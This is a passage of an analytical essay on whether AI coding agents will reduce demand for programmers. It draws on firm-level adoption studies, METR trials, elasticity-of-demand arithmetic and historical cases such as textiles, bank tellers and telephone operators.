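Having few tasks is a risk in itself, according to Imas. If AI takes over one task in a job of 20, a person must still do the other 19, but if that task is the whole job, the job is gone. Employers also have more reason to invest in automating a narrow job. Suppose two companies each employ 200 people at $100,000 a year, and automating one task costs $10 million. If that task is the whole job, automating it saves $20 million a year. If it is one of 20 equal tasks, automating it saves at most $1 million a year, and only if the company can cut ten staff as a result.

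Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure to AI. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. Long-haul drivers mostly just drive, because other people handle loading and logistics, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on some routes. A consultant has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. One reader of Imas's post drew a less comforting conclusion for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". If employers invest in automating a job only once AI can handle its last few tasks, the job could look safe until shortly before it disappears.

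The number of tasks in a job is a rough guide to its risk, because it depends on how finely somebody divides the work. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks for the average occupation. Besides driving, a truck driver inspects and refuels the vehicle and keeps records, but those tasks don't protect the driver much because someone at a depot can do them. A job is at risk when the tasks AI can't do are few or easy to give to somebody else, which combines Imas's point with Garicano's.

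By this standard, "programmers" are again several groups. Someone who only turns detailed specifications into code has a narrow job, as does a freelancer who writes small, well-defined scripts. One of the ten dental software developers, who talks to clinics, plans changes and repairs the system when bookings fail, is closer to the consultant. New graduates often start with small fixes that someone else has specified, so their jobs are nearer the narrow end even when they have the same title as other programmers.

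### Do deciding and delivering resist automation?

In all these models, better AI can take over more of a job. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that "will not be overcome by capability improvements alone", which would protect developers however good AI becomes.

AI as Normal Technology argues that once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. It sees no end to this process, because software keeps getting more complex. It also cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago that much of the difficulty of software lies in working out exactly what it should do, which better tools don't remove. Brooks was right about the tools of his time, but AI, unlike those tools, can discuss a specification with a customer.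 And people can keep moving up to harder decisions only while they make those decisions better than AI. If AI did better there too, a company that insisted on human judgement would lose its advantage. The argument also doesn't establish how many people the harder decisions require.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will still be needed to deliver software. The first is that today's AI is so unreliable that releasing important code without testing and understanding it would threaten a company's survival. A more reliable model would weaken this reason. The second is that societies can choose, through law, professional norms and policy, to keep people accountable for what software does, however capable AI becomes. This is the better argument, although it relies on lawmakers and companies continuing to make that choice when it costs them money. It also protects fewer jobs than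 it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future developers to resemble crane operators, who supervise while the machine does the heavy lifting, and one crane operator lifts what used to take many labourers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the study of GitHub developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. The gap is a good reason not to equate the share of code that AI writes with the share of developers it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the stronger conclusion that even instant and perfect execution would change little, because AI has already compressed most of the executing layer.

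But the study measured code and releases, not hours, so its result is compatible with very different workloads. A person counts as steering a change whether they type one sentence of instruction or spend two days on its design. If developers spend ten minutes on changes that used to take a day, a company could need far fewer of them for the same output, even with a person involved in every change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the hours people spend deciding and delivering will not fall much as models improve. The chain model implies that those hours will fall, perhaps suddenly, once agents are reliable enough to need fewer checks. Testing these predictions would require companies to publish the human hours behind each release, year after year.

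## If each programmer produces more, will fewer be needed?

Economists now have data from inside many software teams and can measure how much more those teams produce with AI. Whether fewer programmers will be needed also depends on how much more software customers will buy.

### How much more do programmers produce?

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose product lets managers track their engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, assigned tasks and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes in a firm's work after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it. The comparison is fair if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed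 alike. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security reviews, legal approval and pilots took some firms much longer than others for reasons unrelated to growth.

| Increase after a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% | 30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 5% | 23% |

All three increases for agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits is. The firms' output of finished software grew much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that teams completed and put into use, and the whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly, and for agents the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks had not become bigger, judging by a model that predicts how long each one would take an engineer.

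Review delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. This corresponds to the heavy-checking column of the dental example, measured across hundreds of companies. The figures average over everyone at a firm, including people who barely use the tools. Agents have also become much stronger since March 2026.

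Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, estimate how tightly the human stages limit output. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, they put it at 0.25, which is low. Suppose code (X) and human effort (H) count equally at one stage. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

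output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code grows without limit, output rises by only 26 percent, unless people put in more effort or AI takes over part of the human stage.

A mid-sized business software company took that second route. In June 2025 its technology chief told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when the company came close to the target. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 percent when the developer first used AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the old level in the strictest comparison. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. Developers gained most in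 newer parts of the code and hardly at all in old ones.

The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. By the end of the study, developers were not undoing or repairing changes more often than before, so the lighter review had done no visible damage. If that holds elsewhere, the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found will ease. But the company is a favourable case because it put no limit on AI use. Pull requests are also a poor measure of output once management has made them the target.

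### What the randomised trials found

METR, the organisation that measures AI's time horizons, has also run randomised trials of how AI affects developers' speed. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had sped them up, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

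The follow-up began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, which is about 22 percent more work per hour. The new recruits took 4 percent less time. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits, so both include no effect.

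METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off other developers. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

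Developers report much larger figures when asked directly. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how valuable their work had become was 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on the wording of the question. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. For example, a researcher who has an AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days on something that hardly matters to the project.

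Value is the better figure for predicting jobs, since customers don't pay for speed. But the value figures rest on people's own estimates of what they would have achieved without AI. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates were in 2025, gave the lowest figures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoided self-reports by having an AI judge how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. For seven members of METR's technical staff, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true gain substantially lower.

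### From output to jobs

Imas uses the example of a calculator company to show why a productivity gain can cut jobs or create them. Ten workers make one calculator each per day, and then each learns to make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the company keeps one worker and dismisses nine. If a lower price leads customers to buy more than a hundred a day, the company has to hire.

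Whether higher productivity raises or lowers the number of programmers needed depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose productivity rises by a factor g and the elasticity is e.

1. Each unit of output now takes 1/g as much labour.
2. If the price falls in proportion, it drops to 1/g of its old level.
3. Customers then buy g^e times as much.
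4. The labour needed is the number of units times the labour per unit, or g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1).

If each programmer produces 50 percent more (g = 1.5), employment rises by about 22 percent when the elasticity e is 1.5, stays the same when e is 1, and falls by about 18 percent when e is 0.5. For any gain, employment rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1, and a larger gain makes the change bigger. With a tenfold gain, employment more than triples when e is 1.5 and falls by 68 percent when e is 0.5.

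The dental software team with light checking did the same work with eight people instead of ten, a gain of 1.25. The formula gives eight if the elasticity is zero, meaning clinics buy no more software however far the price falls. If the whole industry gained as much and demand had an elasticity of 1.5, it would need about 11 developers for every ten it has now.

The formula assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the cost of programming. Often it falls by less, because a software company also pays for sales staff, support and servers. If developers' pay makes up half of the price, a 50% gain in their productivity lowers the price by only a sixth. The company may also keep the saving as profit and not lower the price at all.

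| Elasticity of demand | Price falls by a third (full saving) | Price falls by a sixth | Price does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +22% | −12% | −33% |
| 1 | 0% | −20% | −33% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% | −33% |

When the price falls by a sixth, the elasticity has to be above 2.2 for employment to grow. Optimists who argue that demand for software is elastic therefore also have to assume that software will get cheaper. The table leaves out improvements in quality. A company that doesn't cut its prices may still use AI to improve its product, and better software can attract buyers as a lower price does.

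The saving can also go to employees as higher pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that output per hour at American software publishers rose by 12.9 percent in 2025, while hourly pay, including benefits and bonuses, rose by 11.9 percent. The labour cost of a unit of software therefore fell by only 0.9 percent, which gave companies little reason to cut prices. Over the long run this cost has fallen by 4.2 percent a year, so 2025 may be an exception. Average pay also rises when companies hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

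### What adopting firms did with their staff

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. For all employees, counted from LinkedIn profiles, their estimates rule out declines of more than 2.9 percent. For engineers, counted by activity in Jellyfish's data, they rule out only declines of more than 13.8 percent.

If output per engineer rose by 12 percent, the most that Chen and Stratton's output estimates allow, and customers wanted no additional software, firms would need 11 percent fewer engineers. The study's estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size. The study shows that the firms did not dismiss engineers on a large scale, but it can't show whether demand for software is elastic.

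Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, give a reason to distrust comparisons based on when firms adopt AI tools. Among the 5,414 large firms in their data, those that later bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had hired much faster than the others during the 2021 boom and slowed more sharply in 2022. A simple comparison around the adoption date links Copilot to 1.8 percent more technical staff but 5.1 percent less technical hiring, so an economist could use the same data to argue either side.

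They solved this by using the timing of contract reviews. All the firms already stored their code with GitHub, under contracts whose review dates were set before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Buying new software is easier during a review, because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their growth. Among firms that adopted because of a review, technical hiring was 29 percent lower a year later, at about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Departures and the total number of technical staff did not change.

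These results fit together because a hiring cut takes time to show up in staff numbers. The average firm in the sample had about 8,300 employees, roughly 1,000 of them technical, so 16 fewer hires per quarter is about 1.5 percent of the technical staff. If that continued for a year and departures stayed the same, the technical staff would shrink by about 6 percent, which is well within what Chen and Stratton could have missed. Most of the lost hires would have been junior people in roles with a lot of coding. The data end in June 2025, so the result mostly reflects tools that suggest code rather than agents that work alone.

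What happens at one firm can also differ from what happens to the occupation. A developer whom a large company doesn't hire may find work at a smaller one. Conversely, a firm that uses AI to cut its prices takes customers from competitors, and it may keep all its developers while the competitors let theirs go. Demand for one company's product responds more to price than demand for software as a whole, so evidence from firms that adopt AI can make the effect on programmers look better than it is across the industry.

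### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that steam engines that needed less coal for the same work had led people to burn more coal. Cheap steam power had made many new uses worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and people who expect AI to create programming jobs often appeal to it. They compare programmers' hours to coal and software to steam power.

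The paradox occurs only when the elasticity of demand is above 1. People will buy more software when it gets cheaper at any elasticity above zero, so an increase in software doesn't show that programmers' jobs are safe. For example, if each programmer produces 50 percent more, the whole gain goes into lower prices and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 22 percent more software but the industry needs 18 percent fewer programmers.

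Lower prices don't create enough new demand to preserve jobs when customers already have nearly all they want. A dental clinic needs one appointment system and won't buy a second if the price halves, although it may pay for reminders and insurance forms that used to cost too much. Bookkeeping has even less room to grow, since a company needs one set of accounts however cheap they become. The same productivity gain could therefore add jobs in programming and remove them in accounting.

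The paradox also fails if the new uses no longer need the old input. The steam engines Jevons studied still burned coal for every job, however efficient they became. Cheaper software can raise demand for programmers only while each new piece of software needs some of their time. If agents could specify, write and check software by themselves, cheaper software would increase demand for computing power but not for programmers.

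### Has demand for software outrun productivity?

The best-known case that demand for software has outgrown programmers' productivity comes from the economist James Bessen of Boston University. His *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, and Bessen concludes that demand is elastic enough for productivity gains to add jobs.

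Bessen does not give the years for the 9.3 percent, but it is probably the average since 2003. If it covered only 2022 to 2025, the number of developers would have grown by about 3 percent a year, or 10 percent in total. Instead, it grew by 400,000 from 2.1 million, or 19 percent, in little more than three years. To fit his other figures, output since 2022 must have grown by nearly 12 percent a year. This higher rate strengthens his claim that demand has kept ahead of productivity so far.

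Official figures for software publishers show a smaller gap between growth in output and growth in productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes them on its data site as *Real Sectoral Output for Information* (2026), *Labor Productivity for Information* (2026) and *Hours Worked for Information* (2026).

| Change on the year before | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
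| Software output | +15.3% | +11.4% | +3.8% | +12.1% |
| Output per hour | +0.5% | +6.9% | +4.0% | +12.9% |
| Hours worked | +14.7% | +4.2% | −0.3% | −0.7% |

Between 2022 and 2025, software publishers' output grew by 30 percent and their output per hour by 26 percent, so hours rose by only 3 percent, and hours have fallen slightly since 2023. Productivity in these companies has caught up with demand. They employ 655,000 people, including sales and support staff, so most of the 2.5 million developers must work elsewhere, for example in banks or consulting firms. Bessen's count can therefore rise while hours at software publishers fall. The bureau warns that its productivity figures combine many influences, including the use of contractors, so the 2025 jump doesn't measure AI's effect.

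The table also shows a weakness in Bessen's inference. In 2022 output rose by 15.3 percent although output per hour barely moved, so falling labour costs can't explain the growth. Demand also rises for other reasons, such as richer customers, cheap credit or the spread of smartphones. Raymond and Dillon found that monthly technical hiring climbed from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of technical staff during 2021. It began to fall in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, ten months before companies could buy Copilot.

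If demand also grows by a factor d for other reasons, employment changes by a factor of d × g^(e−1). Bessen's figures show the total change in employment but don't let us separate d from e. Output per developer grew by about 4.2 percent a year between 2003 and 2025. If falling prices caused all of the growth in output, the elasticity is about 2.2. An elasticity of only 0.5 fits the data equally well if demand grew by about 7 percent a year for other reasons. A Federal Reserve paper separates some of these effects by calculating how the number of coders would have changed if they had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. This isolates changes specific to coders, but it doesn't show whether an industry grew because its prices fell.

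The two explanations lead to very different predictions. Bessen argues that output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while jobs grew, so another 50 percent should add jobs too. At the average pace of those years, a 50 percent gain took about ten years. Suppose AI delivers it almost at once and prices fall in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is 2.2, employment rises by about 60 percent and the speed of the gain hardly matters. If it is 0.5, employment falls by 18 percent, and the speed matters a great deal because the occupation would need more than four years to recover at the earlier rate of job growth.

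Bessen accepts that demand can change, as it did in textiles, where cheaper cloth added jobs for more than a century until people had enough of it. He sees no sign of such a change in software yet, but thinks other occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs.

App stores offer an early test for consumer software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, which distributes open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps found almost no users. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones; the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies buy or build for their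 own use, where cheaper development might finally let them get to requests that have waited for years.

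## What did earlier automation do to workers, including programmers?

Bessen uses the textile industry to warn that demand for software could one day run out. The industry is one of a few cases that people often cite when they argue about AI and jobs. The others are usually bank tellers, telephone operators, travel agents and radiologists. These cases turned out differently, and the apparent outcome of each often depends on the year in which the account ends.

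### Textiles

In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile jobs quadrupled, according to Bessen's figures in Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong*. With four times the workers and a fiftieth of the labour per yard, the mills must have been producing something like 200 times as much cloth.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of American data on textiles, steel and cars to explain why employment in these industries grew and later declined. In the early 1800s, cloth was too expensive for most of the uses people had for it. Each price cut made many more uses affordable, and sales grew faster than the labour per yard fell. By the mid-20th century, cloth was cheap enough for almost anything people wanted to do with it. Further price cuts sold little more, so productivity gains began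 to eliminate jobs instead of adding them. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused part of that loss, especially from the mid-1990s.

By 1900, textile employment had grown for a century and showed no sign of the decline to come. The record number of software developers in early 2026 is likewise weak evidence about the next decade.

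More jobs did not always mean better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the real wages of British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo first expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what he saw in textiles. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that automation also pushed workers into factories where supervisors watched them closely and they had little control over their work, a loss that wage figures don't measure.

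### Bank tellers

Banks installed cash machines in large numbers in the 1980s, and many people expected tellers to disappear. The number of tellers in the United States grew instead, and economists often cite this as evidence that automation can create jobs.

| Year | Bank tellers in the US |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

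The 1970 figure comes from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Much of the growth in teller jobs after 1970 came before cash machines were common. Fortune (2026) describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. The American labour force grew by more than 40 percent in those years, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

Bank teller employment held up because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist (2015) summarises this explanation, which Bessen published the same year. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. These changes nearly cancel out, since 13 × 1.43 is about 19 tellers for every 20 before. States were also relaxing their limits on where banks could open branches, so cash machines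 explain only part of the growth in branches.

In 2006, official forecasters still expected the number of tellers to grow about as fast as the average occupation over the next decade. Instead, it fell by 44 percent by 2025. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts the cash machine story up to 2010 but objects that it leaves out the decline that followed mobile banking. It puts that decline at two thirds, which is more than the government's counts show. A narrower series, FRED's *Employed full time*, shows full-time tellers falling 39 percent, from 342,000 in 2007 to 209,000 in 2017. The paper also notes that the job changed before teller numbers fell. Banks wanted tellers to sell investments and other products, and a person who was good at cashing cheques was not necessarily good at selling.

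Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, but smartphones gave customers less reason to go there. The number of US bank branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025). *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) found that closures were more common where customers used digital banking and moved their money to get better interest rates. (This Narayanan is not the computer scientist.) Branches also need fewer tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* describes cash machines that issue cards and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers in several places. The number of tellers has fallen by 39 percent since 2010, about twice the fall in branches since 2014, so each branch probably has about a quarter fewer tellers.

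A coding agent that helps the dental software company's ten developers write code faster resembles the cash machine. One that lets the clinics build their own appointment software resembles the smartphone, because the clinics would no longer need the company or the other work its developers do. Even so, someone who became a bank teller at 25 in 1980 could have worked until 55 before the decline in teller jobs was well under way.

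### Telephone operators

Until about 1920, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross note that operator was the most common job for white American-born women under 20. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the American network, replaced local operators city by city with switches that customers controlled by dialing.

Similar cities automated their telephone exchanges at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that had automated by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city automated, which eliminated about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white,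 American-born women. Because most operators stayed only briefly, the change may have closed off a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow, from one census to the next, women who already worked as operators, because many had changed their names when they married. They compared these women with similar working women in the same neighbourhood and with operators in cities that had not changed over. The table shows how much the changeover altered an operator's chances ten years later.

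| Age at the first census | Still a telephone operator | Working at all |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 points | −3 to −4 points (uncertain) |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 points | −3 points (uncertain) |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 points | −7 points |

These numbers are small partly because most of the women would have left the job within ten years anyway. Across all ages, about a third of those who would have stayed lost the chance to. Women who were still working had moved to occupations that paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. When the US Women's Bureau interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and for lower pay, and 27 were in neither group.

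Younger women, who would have become operators a few years later, did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other employers hired more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, though their data can't rule out a change of up to 10 percent. The recovery came from employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for example, began to hire medical stenographers. Cheaper phone calls did not cause the recovery. Telephone companies usually raised their prices after a changeover, and the new system saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

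The recovery also depended on the local economy. Employment did fall after the changeover in cities the Great Depression hit hardest, and results were worse in manufacturing towns, where most employers hired men. A programmer displaced during a recession would probably have a harder time than one displaced during a boom.

AT&T replaced its telephone operators slowly, which gave people time to adjust. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) reports that inventors had built an automatic switch in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators, who once made up more than half of its workforce. Almost everything else the company did depended on how operators worked, so it had to change those activities too. Programmers adopted coding agents within a few years, partly because an agent works with the same files and tools that people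 use.

### Travel agents and radiologists

The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* reports that the number of US travel agents fell by nearly 50 percent between 2000 and 2012, and that the number on LinkedIn rose by 63 percent between 2024 and 2025. But Silicon Continent puts 2026 employment more than 60 percent below its peak, so the LinkedIn increase may mostly reflect people who sell trips as a side job. Relative pay has recovered, but only for agents who stayed in the occupation.

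People who doubt predictions about AI like to cite radiologists. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals ignored this advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. A study Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, which is well within the range of estimates for the share of time developers spend coding.

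In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano explains cases like this with an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do a task without a person. Below the threshold, AI makes the person more productive, as cruise control helps a driver. Above it, AI replaces the person, as a self-driving car does. The threshold is higher in jobs that mix many tasks and depend on relationships, such as radiology, where doctors talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases besides reading scans.

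That explains why Hinton was wrong about 2026, but it doesn't mean radiologists are safe. Below the threshold, better AI brings more work and higher pay, and this may continue until just before the threshold is crossed. Radiologists could therefore look safe until then, as bank tellers did in 2006.

### Earlier attempts to automate programming

Programmers have been automating their own work for seventy years. In the early 1950s they wrote programs in the computer's own codes or in short abbreviations for them. A compiler is a program that translates something closer to algebra or English into those codes. In 1954 the IBM team developing FORTRAN, the first widely used language with a compiler, predicted that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. When FORTRAN came out in 1957, it eliminated most of what the team had meant by coding, at least for scientific work. People then began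 to call writing FORTRAN "coding," and far more people did it than had coded before.

COBOL followed in 1960. A committee of computer makers, business users and government departments designed it to look like English so that managers could read programs and perhaps write them. Few managers did, and companies instead hired large numbers of COBOL programmers, as some still do.

By the early 1980s, computers were spreading faster than companies could hire programmers. James Martin, a well-known consultant, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* that users would have to build more of their own software. He hoped they would use "fourth-generation" languages, in which the user describes the result and the system works out the steps. A manager could ask for a list of overdue accounts by region, for example, without explaining how to search the files. These languages worked well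 for reports and database searches, but users still needed a programmer for requests the designers had not foreseen. Spreadsheets came closer to what Martin wanted. Accountants now build financial models that would have needed a programmer in 1975, and official statistics count them as accountants.

Later in the decade, companies bought computer-aided software engineering tools. Analysts drew diagrams of a company's data and procedures, which the tools were supposed to turn into a program. But a program has to handle every exception, and a diagram that included them all was about as hard to produce as the code. The diagrams also went out of date once programmers edited the code by hand. In 1993 the US General Accounting Office found little evidence that the tools had improved quality or productivity.

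Bessen lists structured coding, automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software among the tools that raised developers' output while the number of developers grew. But each step also removed work that had been some people's whole job. The narrow occupation of computer programmer has been shrinking for decades, while the broader group of developers has grown. This history is therefore more reassuring for developers who decide what to build than for those who turn finished specifications into code.

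### Do the old reasons still hold?

The best-known explanation for these disappointments comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s. His 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from tools such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language, and essential ones, which come from the problem itself. In the dental software, deciding what happens when two receptionists book the same appointment at the same time is an essential difficulty that no programming language removes.

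Brooks predicted that no single tool would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and gave a simple calculation to support it. If a share a of the work is accidental and a tool eliminates all of it, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold gain therefore requires 90 percent of the work to be accidental. Brooks thought earlier inventions, above all compilers, had already removed too much of the accidental work for such a gain to be possible. In the studies of how developers spend their time, coding takes between 9 and 61 percent of the week. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.6. For the dental team, which spends 30 percent of its hours on code and tests, the factor would be 1.4. These figures are only illustrations, because coding time also includes design decisions and so differs from accidental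 difficulty.

The evidence from companies fits Brooks so far. After firms adopted agents, Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent in finished software. But by Brooks's calculation, programmers are safe only while tools can't deal with the essential part of the work, and coding agents now deal with some of it, well or badly. COBOL and the design tools made the user spell out every case, while a coding agent accepts a vague request and fills in the rest. If a clinic asks for online booking, the agent will decide what happens when a patient cancels an hour before the appointment, perhaps without mentioning it. In the 1980s, users couldn't replace programmers mainly because they had to describe everything exactly, and that obstacle has largely gone. The remaining difficulty is noticing which decisions the agent has made and knowing whether the clinic would agree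 with them.

Brooks also quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones people already had. By this account, plain English is just the next language. The comparison is useful but incomplete. A compiler translates a program reliably, and hardly anybody reads its output. Coding agents automate less completely, because they can produce two different programs from the same request and somebody has to check them. If agents became as reliable as compilers, developers could stop reading code, as they stopped reading machine instructions, and would only have to decide what the software should do.

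Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, gave a different reason in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and not the code. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activities it supports and why each part is the way it is, and can see how a new request fits the existing program.

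Naur described a group that had written a compiler and handed it to another group that wanted to extend it. The new group had the code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it still repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have spoiled its design. The original programmers saw the problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Years later, after other people had worked on the compiler without them, its design had become almost useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that documentation alone can't revive it.

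A coding agent that starts each task by reading the code is in much the same position as the new group. He and colleagues found that developers gained most from AI in newer parts of the code and hardly at all in old ones. Naur's theory would predict this, because much of what people know about old code was never written down. But old code may also have fewer tests and stranger conventions, which could explain the same result. Agents can also reconstruct a good deal from the code itself, which is why developers in the recorded sessions asked for explanations so often. An approximate understanding of the program may be enough for most changes, even if not for the hardest ones.

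When people wrote the code, they built the theory Naur describes in the process. If agents write it and people only approve it, that theory may not exist in anybody's head. The team may not notice until it needs a change that the agent can't make. By then, the few people who understand the system could be more valuable than ever, or there could be none left.

### Work that did not exist before

Cheaper cloth created jobs in the same industry, while the young women who would have become operators found work elsewhere. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe both effects as part of a balance. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour. Higher productivity increases demand for the tasks people still do. Companies also invent new tasks, such as taking notes for doctors, in which people have an advantage over machines.

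In the simplest version of their model, people do a share s of all tasks and receive the same share of income as wages. With total output Y and L workers, the average wage is

w = s × Y / L

Suppose people do 60 percent of the tasks, and automation reduces this to 50 percent. Output has to rise by 20 percent to keep the average wage the same (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2). If output rises by less, wages fall even though the economy grows, which may be part of what happened to the weavers. If new tasks bring the share back to 60 percent, wages grow as fast as output. The telephone switch was close to the worst case for wages, since it replaced many workers and saved very little. Wages still did not clearly fall, which suggests that the new office work contributed a lot.

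*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes in its summary of this research that the quality of a machine is not enough to predict its effect on workers. New tasks don't always make up for automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 estimates for the US show that they roughly did between 1947 and 1987, but fell behind in the following three decades.

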